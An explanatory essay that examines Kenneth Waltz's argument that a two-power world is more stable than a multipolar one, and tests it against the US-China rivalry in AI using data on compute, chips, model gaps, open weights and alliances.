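# Are two great powers safer than many? Waltz's argument for bipolar stability and the US-China contest over AI

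## What Waltz claimed and what he meant by stability

Polarity is the number of great powers in the world. International-relations scholars call a world with two of them bipolar and a world with three or more multipolar, and since the early Cold War they have argued about which is more likely to end in a great war. Kenneth N. Waltz (1924–2013), an American political scientist, made the best-known case for two. He thought that the United States and the Soviet Union, despite their hostility, kept the world steadier than the five or more great powers of earlier European history. His argument matters again because the United States and China now lead the world in advanced artificial intelligence.

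In his first book, *Man, the State, and War* (1959), Waltz sorted explanations of war into three kinds: human nature, the political regimes of states, and the distribution of power among states. He found the distribution of power the most persuasive. He applied that explanation to the Cold War in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964), an article for the journal *Daedalus*. In chapter 8 of *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he rebuilt the argument as one consequence of a general theory. The two texts reach similar conclusions about bipolarity, but Waltz uses "stability" differently in each.

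### Anarchy, self-help and balancing

Waltz starts from anarchy, which in this literature means that no authority above states can protect them or enforce their agreements. It does not mean chaos. A state facing an invader has no police to call and must rely on its own forces and whatever help other states choose to give, a condition Waltz calls self-help.

*Notes on Waltz*, a handout from an MIT course, separates two ideas inside that term. One concerns organisation: states have to be ready to defend themselves, since nobody else has the job. The other concerns motive: states act for their own sake and put security first. Waltz borrows from economics to explain why the lack of a world police force should give states these motives. States that neglect power politics fall behind, like firms that go bankrupt, and the rest copy whoever is doing well. The handout objects that states very rarely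 go out of existence, so this kind of selection cannot eliminate many of them. That seems right as a criticism of the general theory, but it does less damage to the argument about two powers, which needs only that each watches the other's strength and tries not to fall behind, as Washington and Moscow plainly did.

Waltz calls a state's efforts not to fall behind "balancing", which can be internal or external. Internal balancing means building up one's own strength, as the United States did when it kept military spending very high after the Second World War. External balancing means gaining allies, as republican France and tsarist Russia did when they joined forces against Germany in the 1890s, though they had almost nothing else in common. On Waltz's account, states in both cases respond to what a rival could do to them, whatever they believe about its intentions. When there are only two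 great powers, neither can find an equally strong ally, so nearly all the balancing between them has to be internal. Much of Waltz's argument that two great powers are safer than many depends on this reliance on internal balancing.

Waltz meant his argument about bipolarity to describe tendencies. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), he recalled that Hans Morgenthau, the foremost realist of the previous generation, liked to repeat Pascal's remark that a shorter nose on Cleopatra would have changed the history of the world, and then ask how anyone could systematise that. Waltz accepted that no theory can predict such accidents, but he thought a theory could still describe the pressures on every state in a given position, whoever governs it. One war between two superpowers would therefore not strictly refute his claim, and one long peace cannot prove it. This makes the claim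 hard to test, because the modern world has had only one pair of superpowers.

### What counts as a pole

A pole is a state whose capabilities put it in the top rank, so that the structure of the whole system depends on it. Waltz lists the relevant capabilities: population and territory, resources, economic capability, military strength, and political stability and competence. He insists that they be judged together, so a country with an outstanding AI industry and little else would not be a pole in his sense. He offers no formula for combining them and thought common sense could usually settle which states were poles. It could for 1950, but it leaves a good deal of room for dispute in borderline cases.

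Waltz counts states, not alliances, as poles. This matters most for 1914, when Europe had split into two armed camps, with Germany and Austria-Hungary on one side and France, Russia and Britain on the other. If two camps made a world bipolar, the First World War would be the strongest evidence against his argument. Waltz replies that Europe was multipolar and had undergone bloc formation, the grouping of states into two hostile alliances, which can happen with any number of poles.

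Waltz had a reason for distinguishing two blocs from two great powers, though a suspicious reader may think he has defined the counterexample away. A bloc of near-equals can lose a great power when one member defects. Italy was formally allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary, but it sat out the first months of the war and joined the other side in 1915. Members of such a bloc have to worry constantly about keeping one another, and Waltz traced much of the danger before 1914 to that worry. The United States could not lose its own population or factories through an ally's defection. The distinction also matters for AI. If a dozen countries lined up behind American technology and another dozen behind Chinese technology, they would form two blocs, but whether the world was also bipolar would depend on how the leading states compared with everyone else.

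### Why two, and why three is worst

When Waltz wrote in 1964, many scholars of the balance of power thought a world with two great powers was less stable than one with several. They drew on the European diplomacy of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. With several great powers, a threatened state could usually find a partner, an enemy might later be useful, and an uncommitted power could join the weaker side. With only two, each saw the other's gain as its own loss, and no third party was strong enough to change the balance. Morgenthau and the systems theorist Morton Kaplan added that uncertainty about who would side with whom made governments careful.

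Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer gave the older view a more exact form in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964), which came out a few months before Waltz's article. They reasoned that each of N powers has N − 1 others to watch, so if it spreads its attention evenly, each rival gets 1/(N − 1) of it, which is all of it with two powers, half with three and a quarter with five. If a quarrel must take up some minimum share of a government's attention before it can grow into a war, then adding powers should make wars rarer, since fewer quarrels will reach the minimum. The assumption that attention is spread evenly is doubtful, because governments concentrate on whoever frightens them most, above all in a crisis, and a quarrel between two of five powers can take up nearly all the attention of both.

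Waltz replied by asking what each number does to the possibilities for balancing. His thresholds in 1979 run as follows.

- **Two.** Neither power can find an ally of its own weight, so each must make good any shortfall by its own efforts. Waltz thought this the best number.
- **Three.** This is the worst. If A and B combine against C, and the three are about equal, C faces twice its own strength and has nobody left to turn to. A and B can divide the spoils, and the system drops back to two.
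- **Four.** This is the lowest tolerable number above two, because the victims of a hostile pair can form a pair themselves.
- **Five.** Many writers gave five a special place. With two powers on each side, the fifth can act as a balancer, holding aloof and then joining whichever side is weaker.

Waltz thought that scholars who relied on a balancer had turned one country's history, Britain's, into a general rule. Britain could play that part only while the continental powers were already close to balance, while it wanted no territory there, and while it was at least as strong as the strongest continental power. A system of five powers does not necessarily meet those conditions. Each added power increases uncertainty by making it harder for states to compare their strengths and harder still to judge how well a coalition will hold together, a point Waltz (2000) repeated two decades later in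 *Structural Realism after the Cold War*. But he saw no further threshold above five, and had no reason to think that a seventh power would change the kind of politics that six already conducted.

The argument about three powers depends on their being roughly equal. If one is stronger than the other two combined, an alliance against it may be their only protection. If the three are about equal, Waltz's reasoning counts against the hope that a third great power, such as a united Europe, would steady the contest between the United States and China. It implies that adding one power of equal weight would be less stable than adding none or adding two.

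### From one meaning of stability to another

In 1964 Waltz used "stability" to mean both how long an international system lasts and how peacefully it adjusts to change. He was not unusual in combining meanings, and Deutsch and Singer included even more. They called a system stable if it was likely to keep its essential features, prevent any single nation from becoming dominant, preserve most of its members and avoid large-scale war. Combining these meanings caused no obvious problem for the Cold War up to 1964, because the system had lasted and the two superpowers had not fought.

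By 1979 Waltz had decided that his earlier definition of stability was a mistake. He wrote that his earlier article had lumped different effects together, and he narrowed the definition to the system's survival. A system is stable if it remains anarchic and the number of its principal powers does not change in a way that matters. A change matters if it crosses a threshold. A fall from seven great powers to five leaves states with much the same options, but a fall from five to two changes what they all have to do to be safe.

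This definition no longer includes peace, so its results look odd at first. Between 1700 and 1945, Sweden, the Netherlands, Spain and Ottoman Turkey fell from the top rank, while Prussia and Russia, and later Italy, Japan and the United States, rose into it. But there were always more than a few great powers, so by the 1979 definition the multipolar system was extremely stable, even during the Seven Years' War, the Napoleonic Wars and the First World War. Waltz estimated that it lasted three centuries. The bipolar system had lasted three decades by 1979, and though he called it robust, he did not expect it to last as long as the multipolar one. It ended in 1991 with the collapse of the Soviet Union.

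In *The Emerging Structure of International Politics*, Waltz (1993) concluded explicitly that multipolar systems last but are prone to war, while the bipolar system was more peaceful but less durable. This is nearly the reverse of what the title of his 1964 article suggests. By 2000 he treated even the number of poles as secondary. He described changes of polarity as large changes that affected the whole system without transforming it. A transformation, in his view, would replace anarchy with something else and so end international politics as such.

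Readers still confuse the two meanings. *Notes on Waltz*, for example, takes "more stable" in the 1979 book to mean more peaceful. That is not how Waltz defined it, but the mistake is easy to make because Chapter 8 opens with a definition about the survival of systems and is then mostly about how wars start, with governments misjudging each other and great powers following an ally into a fight. Waltz had changed what the word meant but kept most of the reasoning that went with the old meaning.

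### Which claim matters for AI

For the United States and China, the main claim to test is the one about peace, in the narrow sense of no war between great powers. The wars in Korea and Vietnam killed millions of people, but neither counts as a failure of bipolar peace in this sense, because the two superpowers did not openly fight each other.

The evidence for this claim is different from the evidence about survival, because it concerns wars between the leading powers rather than how long bipolar systems have existed. The events of 1991 count against the durability of bipolar systems but, if anything, support the claim that they are peaceful, because one of the two poles disappeared without a war. An AI contest could separate the two questions even more sharply. If one side gained a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on the other, without a shot being fired, the bipolar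 system would have proved unstable but peaceful. A terrible war that left both countries standing as the only two great powers would count as stability on the 1979 definition. Durability still matters for its effect on peace, since a government that expects its country to drop out of the top rank may decide to fight while it still can.

Applying Waltz's argument to AI requires a few terms. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are available for anyone to download and run. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, most of it now in large data centres full of specialised chips. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. Compute is expensive and slow to build up, which limits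 how many countries can keep up, but open-weight models can spread around the world in a day and make it easier for more countries to do so.

Waltz's case for bipolar stability consists of several claims that can be judged separately. Few states can assemble the resources of a great power, so once there are only two, the number tends to stay there. Two such powers rely on their own strength and need not follow an ally into war. Each knows its opponent and can judge that opponent's strength. Each reacts to every move the other makes, which wastes money but leaves no challenge unanswered. And two parties reach agreements more easily than many. Critics reply that a declining power may strike first, that nuclear weapons and geography explain the Cold War peace better than bipolarity does, and that the record of wars supports bipolar stability less than Waltz supposed. The claim about resources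 should be examined first, because the others apply only if there are two poles.

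## What keeps the number of great powers at two, and whether AI has two

Waltz expected a world with two great powers to stay that way, because he thought almost no other state could join them. He took the reasoning from economics. A new carmaker has to pay for factories, engineers and dealers before it can sell one competitive car, and economists call such costs barriers to entry. Where the barriers are high, a few large firms share the industry and the list of firms changes slowly. Waltz argued in chapter 8 of *Theory of International Politics* that the top rank of states had come to work in much the same way.

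### Size, weapons and the difficulty of copying

Size was a large part of the reason the Cold War had only two great powers. In the eighteenth century Prussia could join the great powers with a few million people and a very good army, because its rivals were numerous and, by later standards, small. After the Second World War, only the United States and the Soviet Union combined a huge territory and population with advanced industry. Britain, France, West Germany and Japan were too small, and China and India had not yet industrialized enough.

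Modern weapons raised the barrier further because they required so much research. Waltz did not think a country could overcome this barrier by building nuclear bombs. He pointed out that the world was already bipolar in the late 1940s, when the United States had few atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none. The two stood apart because they could develop weapons at the frontier of science, on a large scale, year after year. Britain and France could afford one generation of missiles or submarines, but by then the superpowers were working on the next.

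The obvious objection is that followers can copy. Germany and the United States caught up with British industry in the nineteenth century partly by imitating it, without paying for the inventors' mistakes. Waltz gave four reasons for thinking that a technological lead had since become harder to copy:

- Complicated technologies depend on one another. A country can hardly lead in any of them without the best computers, and even the Soviet Union and France had felt that difficulty.
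- Technology changes so fast that lags lengthen. A country slightly behind often finds itself manufacturing things that are about to become obsolete.
- Some technologies pay only in an enormous home market. The American market came closest to the necessary size, and Waltz expected most big projects to remain national.
- Economic and technological leads would matter more in international politics, partly because the superpowers had reached a military stalemate and partly because scarce raw materials would put a premium on substitutes.

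The growing importance of technology makes a lead more valuable. This can work against the other three points, because a follower will try harder to catch up when the lead matters more.

### What happened to the forecast

Waltz expected the United States and the Soviet Union to stay far ahead of everyone else at least to the end of the millennium, and he thought China's rise to their rank too distant to discuss. China began its economic reforms the year his book came out, and the Soviet Union broke up twelve years later. Jennifer Lind's *Back to Bipolarity* (2024) reports that the Chinese economy grew by about 10 per cent a year from the start of the reforms until 2018, doubling every eight years. At that rate, it became roughly thirty times larger over the whole period.

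The argument doesn't account for the Soviet collapse. Barriers to entry can keep new states from becoming great powers, but they don't keep existing ones from failing, just as a firm protected from new competitors can still go bankrupt. The Soviet Union lost its rank because its economy stagnated and its political system fell apart, not because a third state displaced it. Waltz had listed political stability and competence among the capabilities of a great power, but his forecast in effect assumed that both superpowers would keep them.

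In 1993 Waltz still held that bipolarity endured in an altered state, because Russia could look after itself and no new great power had yet appeared. This claim was strained, since he also thought that nobody any longer held the United States in check. His candidates for the top rank were Germany or a West European state, Japan, and China. Only China has a strong claim to have reached it, and it was the only candidate that already had the size of a superpower. His timing was badly wrong, but the record since 1979 still fits the idea that a great power needs both scale and advanced industry, and that a country lacking one takes decades to acquire it.

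### How many great powers there are today

Scholars disagree about which states are great powers today, though they largely agree about which were in 1900. Lind tries to settle the question by deriving a threshold from past great powers. She starts with a standard list of the great powers between 1820 and 1990. For each decade, she expresses each one's economy and armed forces as a percentage of those of the leading state (Britain in the nineteenth century, the United States in the twentieth). She calls the middle half of those percentages the normal range for a great power.

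| Measure, as a percentage of the leading state | Normal range | Median | China now |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, adjusted for local prices | 17–45 | 27 | 130 |
| GDP multiplied by GDP per head | 8–28 | 15 | 36 |
| Military spending | 23–105 | 48 | 32 |
| Military personnel | 88–267 | 175 | 153 |

Multiplying GDP by GDP per head lowers the scores of poor countries with huge populations, which produce a lot but consume most of it. China's output per head is only about 28 per cent of America's, which cuts its score from 130 to 36, still more than double the median for past great powers. Lind's main lesson is that parity is the wrong benchmark, because the Soviet Union sustained the Cold War for decades with an economy that peaked at about 44 per cent of the American one.

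On this basis Lind concludes that the world is bipolar, and Toft (2025), in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity*, agrees. In Toft's figures, Russia's GDP is about a fifth of America's and its military spending is 8.8 per cent of America's, though its armed forces are as large. India also falls well short on military spending. Japan and Germany have the economies of great powers but have not built the armed forces of great powers.

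This method is a problematic way to support Waltz because Lind's list has six great powers for the years 1950 to 1990, including Britain, France, Germany and China, where Waltz counted two. The threshold is based partly on Cold War France, so it can show that China is a great power in a looser sense than Waltz's, but not that there are only two poles. A quarter of the historical readings also fall below the normal range by construction, so a low score rules Russia out somewhat less firmly than it seems to.

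Lind's case for bipolarity therefore also depends on a wide gap between China and the next most powerful country, and the evidence for this is good. Aspenia Online's *US-China*, an early argument for "emerging bipolarity", proposed the same test and found that China spent about $250 billion on defence in 2018 against India's $66.5 billion. Total research spending in 2017 was $483 billion in the United States, $444 billion in China and $155 billion in Japan.

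Brooks and Wohlforth make the main case for continued American primacy in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-First Century*. They think polarity is too blunt for tracking change, because it explains why a world with one superpower differs from a world with two, but not how far a country has moved from one to the other. In Toft's summary, they and Michael Beckley expect a second pole to be roughly a peer of the first, and China is not. Applied strictly, that standard would have ruled out the Soviet Union on economic grounds, which seems strange. They could reply that the Soviet Union came much closer to the United States in arms than in output, and that China, at a third of American military spending, has not yet come that close in arms. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much weight to put on usable military power now and how much on the economy that could pay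 for it later.

Dylan Motin and John Mearsheimer also look at military capability but count three great powers, with Russia as the third. Mearsheimer's test is whether a state could put up a serious fight in an all-out conventional war against the strongest one. Toft answers that Russia has struggled to beat Ukraine, whose economy and military budget before the war were about a tenth of Russia's. Russia is not fighting Ukraine's resources alone, since Western donors have given Ukraine about €250 billion, but its performance hardly suggests that it could put up a serious fight against the United States. Two remains the best count, and even if Russia did qualify, it would be far from the rough equality with the other two that made Waltz think three was such a bad number.

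### Compute and chips

Waltz would not have judged which states are poles by one technology alone. For AI, the narrower question is whether the two leading states also hold most of the capability, and whether anyone else holds much. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the AI world bipolar. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance, which is the computing power of the large groups of chips that train and run AI models. China had 15 per cent, which left about 10 per cent for all other countries.

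The gap is wider at individual sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, examines one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye identified the cooling units in satellite images, estimated how much heat those units could remove and inferred how much power the computers inside could draw. Using this figure and Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

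To compare sites, Cottier and Bye convert each site's chips into equivalents of the H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. One 910C does about 0.76 of an H100's work, so Horinger has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7 per cent of the total at Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The 90 per cent confidence range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000, and even the top of that range is only an eighth of Colossus 2's total.

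The gap can also be measured in years. In August 2024, the world's largest AI data centre was a Google site with about 80,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's records. Horinger reached that size two years later. It should have about 141,000 by early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The world's largest data centre passed that level between September 2024 and February 2025, so Horinger's lag would grow from two years to about three.

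A single site doesn't measure a country's total compute, and Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese data centres probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. But Huawei had sold only 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. At Cottier and Bye's conversion rate, they come to about 690,000 H100-equivalents, well below Colossus 2 alone. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each chip is less powerful.

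AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable supplies of it to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But over the same two years, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold.

Chinese companies can use far more compute than China makes because they rent it abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying the *South China Morning Post*, puts this rented capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is already a dozen times Horinger's capacity, though foreign governments could cut off access. American policy could also change the balance quickly. CFR's *China’s AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exports of three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing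 power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. The barriers Waltz described came from size and difficulty, but the United States deliberately built part of the barrier in AI and can remove that part.

Electricity is the one important input in which China leads (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). Plentiful power makes it easier to run chips that use a lot of it, but it cannot make up for a lack of chips.

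### Models, money and people

China is much closer to the US in AI models than in data centres. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent. China Daily is a state newspaper, but its figure continues the trend Bloomberg Intelligence found.

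Percentages like these are hard to interpret. Two models can score within a few points of each other because both are near the maximum score, or because the remaining points are for the hardest tasks. A lag in months is more informative. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that Chinese open-weight models were four months behind the leading American models and much cheaper to use. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months.

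Opinion on the gap between US and Chinese models changes quickly. In July, after the Chinese company Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that some analysts thought the model could narrow the gap within weeks. A Chinese lag of four to nine months seems a fair estimate for the end of 2026. These comparisons cover released models, so they could miss a lead that a laboratory keeps to itself.

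Segal also counts models and researchers. American organisations produced forty notable models in 2024, Chinese ones fifteen and European ones three. China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024.

AI research has split along similar lines. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) analysed nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. For each pair of countries, it compared the number of joint papers and citations with the number expected by chance, given how much each country publishes and collaborates overall. Since the 2000s, American and Chinese researchers have worked together and cited each other less than expected, and the gap has grown. The United States had unusually strong ties with 46 countries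 and China with 17.

Gallo and colleagues use "poles" to mean centres of attraction in a network, which is closer to bloc formation than to polarity in Waltz's sense. Their data also end before the recent boom in large language models. Still, no third country has nearly as much pull as the United States or China, though Gallo and colleagues think India may be emerging as a third pole.

### Can a follower still copy?

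China's lag is months in models and years in data centres, and the difference helps to show which of Waltz's reasons still hold.

Waltz's claim that technologies depend on one another describes the chip industry well. Huawei has to improve its chip designs, memory supply, manufacturing and software together, and progress in one helps little while another is stuck. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, poorly documented and unstable, so Chinese developers tend to train on Western chips when they can get them. The situation is slowly improving. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese chips have started to run popular models and are beginning to train some.

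The claim that lags lengthen also fits data centres. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or more than tripled each year. A country that copies last year's largest site will have one that is less than a third the size of this year's.

Waltz's pessimism about imitation looks wrong for AI models. Developers learn from published research and from one another's open-weight models, and they can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. A follower can therefore get much of the benefit of an expensive training run without repeating it. Costs also fall as methods improve, so a follower can match last year's best models for much less than the leader spent on them.

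But a follower that depends on distillation needs a leader to copy from. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among the main threats to Chinese laboratories, alongside export controls. If losing access to the outputs of American models would set these laboratories back by months, then part of their closeness to the frontier depends on that access, though it is hard to know how much. Cheaper methods don't help a follower overtake the leader either, because the leader can use them too and spend the savings on a larger model.

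Open weights benefit countries outside the top two the most. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each and would fit in the memory of about eighteen H100s. Any government, and many universities, could afford that. Someone who downloads the model gets a capability that only the leading laboratories had a few months earlier, and export controls cannot take it back, but they do not get the means to make its successor. Waltz similarly argued that nuclear weapons did not lift a country into the top rank, because they left its economic base unchanged.

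Waltz's argument about home markets no longer gives the United States a special advantage over China, whose economy is larger after adjustment for prices, but it still suggests that both have an advantage over everyone else. He also expected technological leads to become more important, and if anything he underestimated how much they would. Segal points out that if advanced models can speed up the development of new ones, the gap between the leaders and the rest could widen until nobody can close it.

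### Companies as poles

Describing the US and China as two AI powers treats each country as a single actor, but governments build very few AI models. Segal compares the $109 billion of American private investment with about $3.3 billion of federal spending on AI research outside defence in fiscal year 2025. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes three leading American frontier labs competing with a changing group of dozens in China. A ranking of AI capability by owner would have companies at the top.

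Waltz defined the structure of the international system by its strongest actors, though he never claimed that states were the only actors in world politics. Strength in his sense includes the ability to survive without anyone's protection, which companies lack. An AI laboratory depends on a government for its property rights, power supply and physical safety, and that government can tax it, license it or shut it down. Its relationship with its own state is therefore not anarchic.

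This does not make them simply instruments of the state. In late 2025 and early 2026 the American company Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to Segal, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk while the American military was using the company's Claude model to support operations in Iran. The two sides seem to have depended on each other, since the government was still using the product of a company it was punishing, and the company could not object to the government's terms without facing consequences.

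Lind distinguishes actual power from latent power, which a country could mobilise but has not. Japan in 1980 had a great power's economy, at 32 per cent of the American score on the composite measure, but chose to spend only 6 per cent as much as the United States on its military. Capability inside private laboratories is similarly latent until a government can direct it. Washington can therefore do less than the American lead in compute suggests. The size of the gap is unknown, but it is probably small in a real emergency, when a government can compel a great deal.

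China has less of this problem. Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command, even though its interests and the companies' sometimes differ. In *Algorithmic Bipolarity*, Şahin (2026) draws the same contrast for military AI, between an American network of companies, universities and agencies and a Chinese system under central direction. Central direction makes it easier to turn a company's model into a state capability, but it does not relieve the chip shortage.

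The companies would become poles only if they could stop relying on states. Segal raises the possibility that a laboratory that achieved superintelligence might be able to launch cyberattacks, wield political influence or make new weapons on a scale that let it seize power. Counting states would then no longer give the number of great powers, but for now the two governments are still the right units to count.

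### Whether anyone else can join

Segal names the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as middle AI powers. Each hopes to depend less on Washington and Beijing by becoming strong in some part of the supply chain, such as data centres, energy, chips or talent. Several could afford to start. The Horinger data centre cost an estimated $6.4 billion, which a rich Gulf state could easily pay. Keeping up would be harder, because that sum buys about as much computing capacity as the world's largest site had in August 2024, and the record has been more than tripling every year since.

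The number of strong Chinese laboratories is the best reason to doubt that the barrier is so high. If dozens of Chinese companies can get within months of the frontier using far less compute than their American rivals, a French or Korean company might do it too. But the Chinese companies share an enormous home market and the world's largest supply of trained researchers, and no middle power has either. A breakthrough that made compute much less important would help newcomers, but also the two countries that already employ most of the best researchers.

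In theory, a coalition is more promising. The *Aspenia Online* essay noted that the combined economy and defence spending of the European Union's members in 2018 lay between those of the United States and China. Europe as a whole would therefore meet Waltz's requirement of size, and Waltz himself thought a united Europe could become a third superpower. The obstacle is political. Gallo and colleagues found that the most productive European countries work closely with their smaller neighbours but are drifting apart from one another. Britain and Germany have moved towards the United States and away from China, while France, Italy and the Netherlands have moved closer to both.

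For most countries, the realistic choice is whose technology to use. Vashistha (2026) argues in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. Open-weight models reduce this dependence, because a country that runs its own copy can keep using it without anyone's permission, though it must still wait for someone else to release the next model.

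### How far the description fits

The phrase "two-power AI landscape" accurately describes the gap between the top two and everyone else, but it is misleading if it suggests that the two are equals. In May 2025 China had 15 per cent of world cluster performance, a fifth of the American share. Lind's past great powers typically had between 17 and 45 per cent of the leader's GDP, so on a loose comparison China is near the bottom of the range in which a country can still compete seriously. All the other countries together had about 13 per cent of the American share, split among many governments. China is much closer to the United States in released models than in cluster performance, and further behind in chip production.

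Waltz's barriers thus still serve most of their purpose in his argument, because they keep third countries out even though anyone can download a near-frontier model. They do much less to keep the weaker of the two powers from dropping out, as the Soviet Union did in 1991. If Chinese laboratories can go on matching American models a few months late with a fraction of the compute, AI will have two powers for some time. If the quality of models eventually follows the supply of chips, China could drop out of the front rank in AI while remaining a great power in every other respect, a risk its leaders can see from the same figures.

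## Relying on one's own strength instead of on allies

The United States and the Soviet Union had allies all over the world, but Waltz thought that neither needed them to survive, and that this helped keep the peace. A great power that needs an ally has to care about the ally's quarrels, while one that can match its rival alone can stay out of them, or even punish the ally for starting them.

### Austria-Hungary in 1914 and Suez in 1956

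In June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and the government in Vienna decided to crush Serbia. Germany had no quarrel of its own with Serbia, but it lay between France and Russia, and Austria-Hungary was its only dependable ally among the great powers. If Austria-Hungary fell apart, Germany would face both neighbours alone. Austria-Hungary's leaders knew this, so Germany could not credibly threaten to stay out. Waltz argues that Russia was tied to France in the same way, because a German victory over France would have been a defeat for Russia too. Any member of an alliance could therefore commit the others to a war they had no power to prevent.

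Many historians think that Germany pushed Austria-Hungary forward rather than being dragged in by it. Kaiser Wilhelm II promised Austria-Hungary his support in early July, and his government urged it to act quickly. But Germany's need for its ally still mattered, since one reason for the promise was the fear that Austria-Hungary would soon be too weak to be useful.

Waltz contrasts Germany's support for Austria-Hungary with the American response to the Suez crisis of 1956. After Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal, Britain and France secretly agreed with Israel to attack it. They hoped that the United States would go along once the attack had begun, much as Austria-Hungary had counted on Germany, but President Eisenhower demanded that they stop. Investors were selling the pound, and the United States blocked the emergency loans Britain needed until Britain gave way. (Waltz wrote in 1979 that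 both allies came under financial pressure, but in his 1988 article he changed this to one of them, which fits the record better.) The United States could oppose its allies because Britain and France depended on American protection far more than it depended on theirs.

The comparison is uneven because Austria-Hungary's leaders believed that their empire might not survive, while nobody was about to destroy Britain or France over Suez. A closer parallel would be a Soviet attack on West Germany. The United States had promised to fight if that happened and kept a large army there to show that it meant it. Suez therefore shows that a superpower could choose which of its allies' quarrels to join, not that it would stay out of all of them.

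### What a superpower could afford to lose

Military spending within the Cold War alliances was very unequal. In 1976 the United States accounted for roughly three-fifths of NATO's military spending, and West Germany, the next largest spender, for about a tenth. Western estimates put the Soviet share of Warsaw Pact spending at around nine-tenths. In money, at least, the United States could have replaced West Germany's contribution by raising its own budget by about a sixth. Germany had only weeks in July 1914, so no amount of spending could have replaced the Austro-Hungarian army in time.

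China is a harder case for Waltz because each superpower lost it as an ally. The United States lost a friendly government there when the Communists won the civil war in 1949, and the Soviet Union lost its largest ally when the two Communist governments fell out around 1960. Either loss would have transformed the old European balance, but after each one the same two superpowers still faced each other. The losses did bring military burdens. Chinese troops fought the Americans to a stalemate in Korea, and by the mid-1970s the Soviet Union kept more than forty divisions near the Chinese border. Waltz's point holds because Moscow could pay for those divisions itself and still keep up with the United States.

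Western Europe as a whole is a more serious difficulty for Waltz's argument. Its combined economy was larger than the Soviet one, so if it had all sided with Moscow, the United States would have had trouble making up the difference by its own efforts. The argument works less well for the allies together than for any one of them, and American governments worried constantly that one defection would lead to others.

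Still, a superpower was free to plan its strategy mainly around its chief opponent. Members of an alliance of near-equals have to agree on a strategy, and they may have to change it further to attract a new partner or keep an old one from leaving. Waltz described this as a reversal of the old diplomacy, in which states changed partners easily and so had little freedom in strategy. The superpowers had a great deal of that freedom, though they were stuck with their partners.

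### Dragged in, or leaving it to others

Waltz blamed dependence on allies for two opposite failures. Before 1914 the great powers followed their partners too readily, and before 1939 they held back, hoping someone else would stop Hitler. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, call the first failure chain-ganging, after prisoners shackled together so that one who falls pulls down the rest, and the second buck-passing. They object that an explanation that covers both a policy and its opposite explains very little.

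Their solution is to add a second cause, whether leaders think attack or defence is easier. If attack looks easy, an ally may collapse within weeks, so its partners have to rush in at full strength. If defence looks easy, the ally can probably hold out by itself and wear the attacker down, so waiting seems to involve little risk or sacrifice. Neither failure should occur with only two great powers, since no ally is important enough to follow into a disastrous war and no third state is strong enough to hold off one great power for the other.

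In 1914 nearly everyone expected quick victories. The German war plan sent most of the army against France first, which made Germany more dependent on Austria-Hungary to help hold off the Russians. France also wanted Russia committed, almost regardless of the consequences. During a Balkan crisis in 1912, the French defence minister reproached a Russian attaché because Russia had responded too weakly to Austrian military measures.

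By the late 1930s, the memory of the trenches had convinced most governments that attacks failed. In September 1938 Hitler would have needed the bulk of his forces to overcome Czechoslovakia's 34 divisions, and France would have had an advantage of seven to one in the west, where Germany had built only 517 bunkers. But Britain offered no help, and France did not fight. A year later Britain did promise help, so France went to war over Poland, although Germany by then had 11,283 bunkers and 35 divisions available in the west. The governments of 1914 and of the late 1930s had both judged the military situation almost exactly wrong, since defenders were strong in 1914 and Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940.

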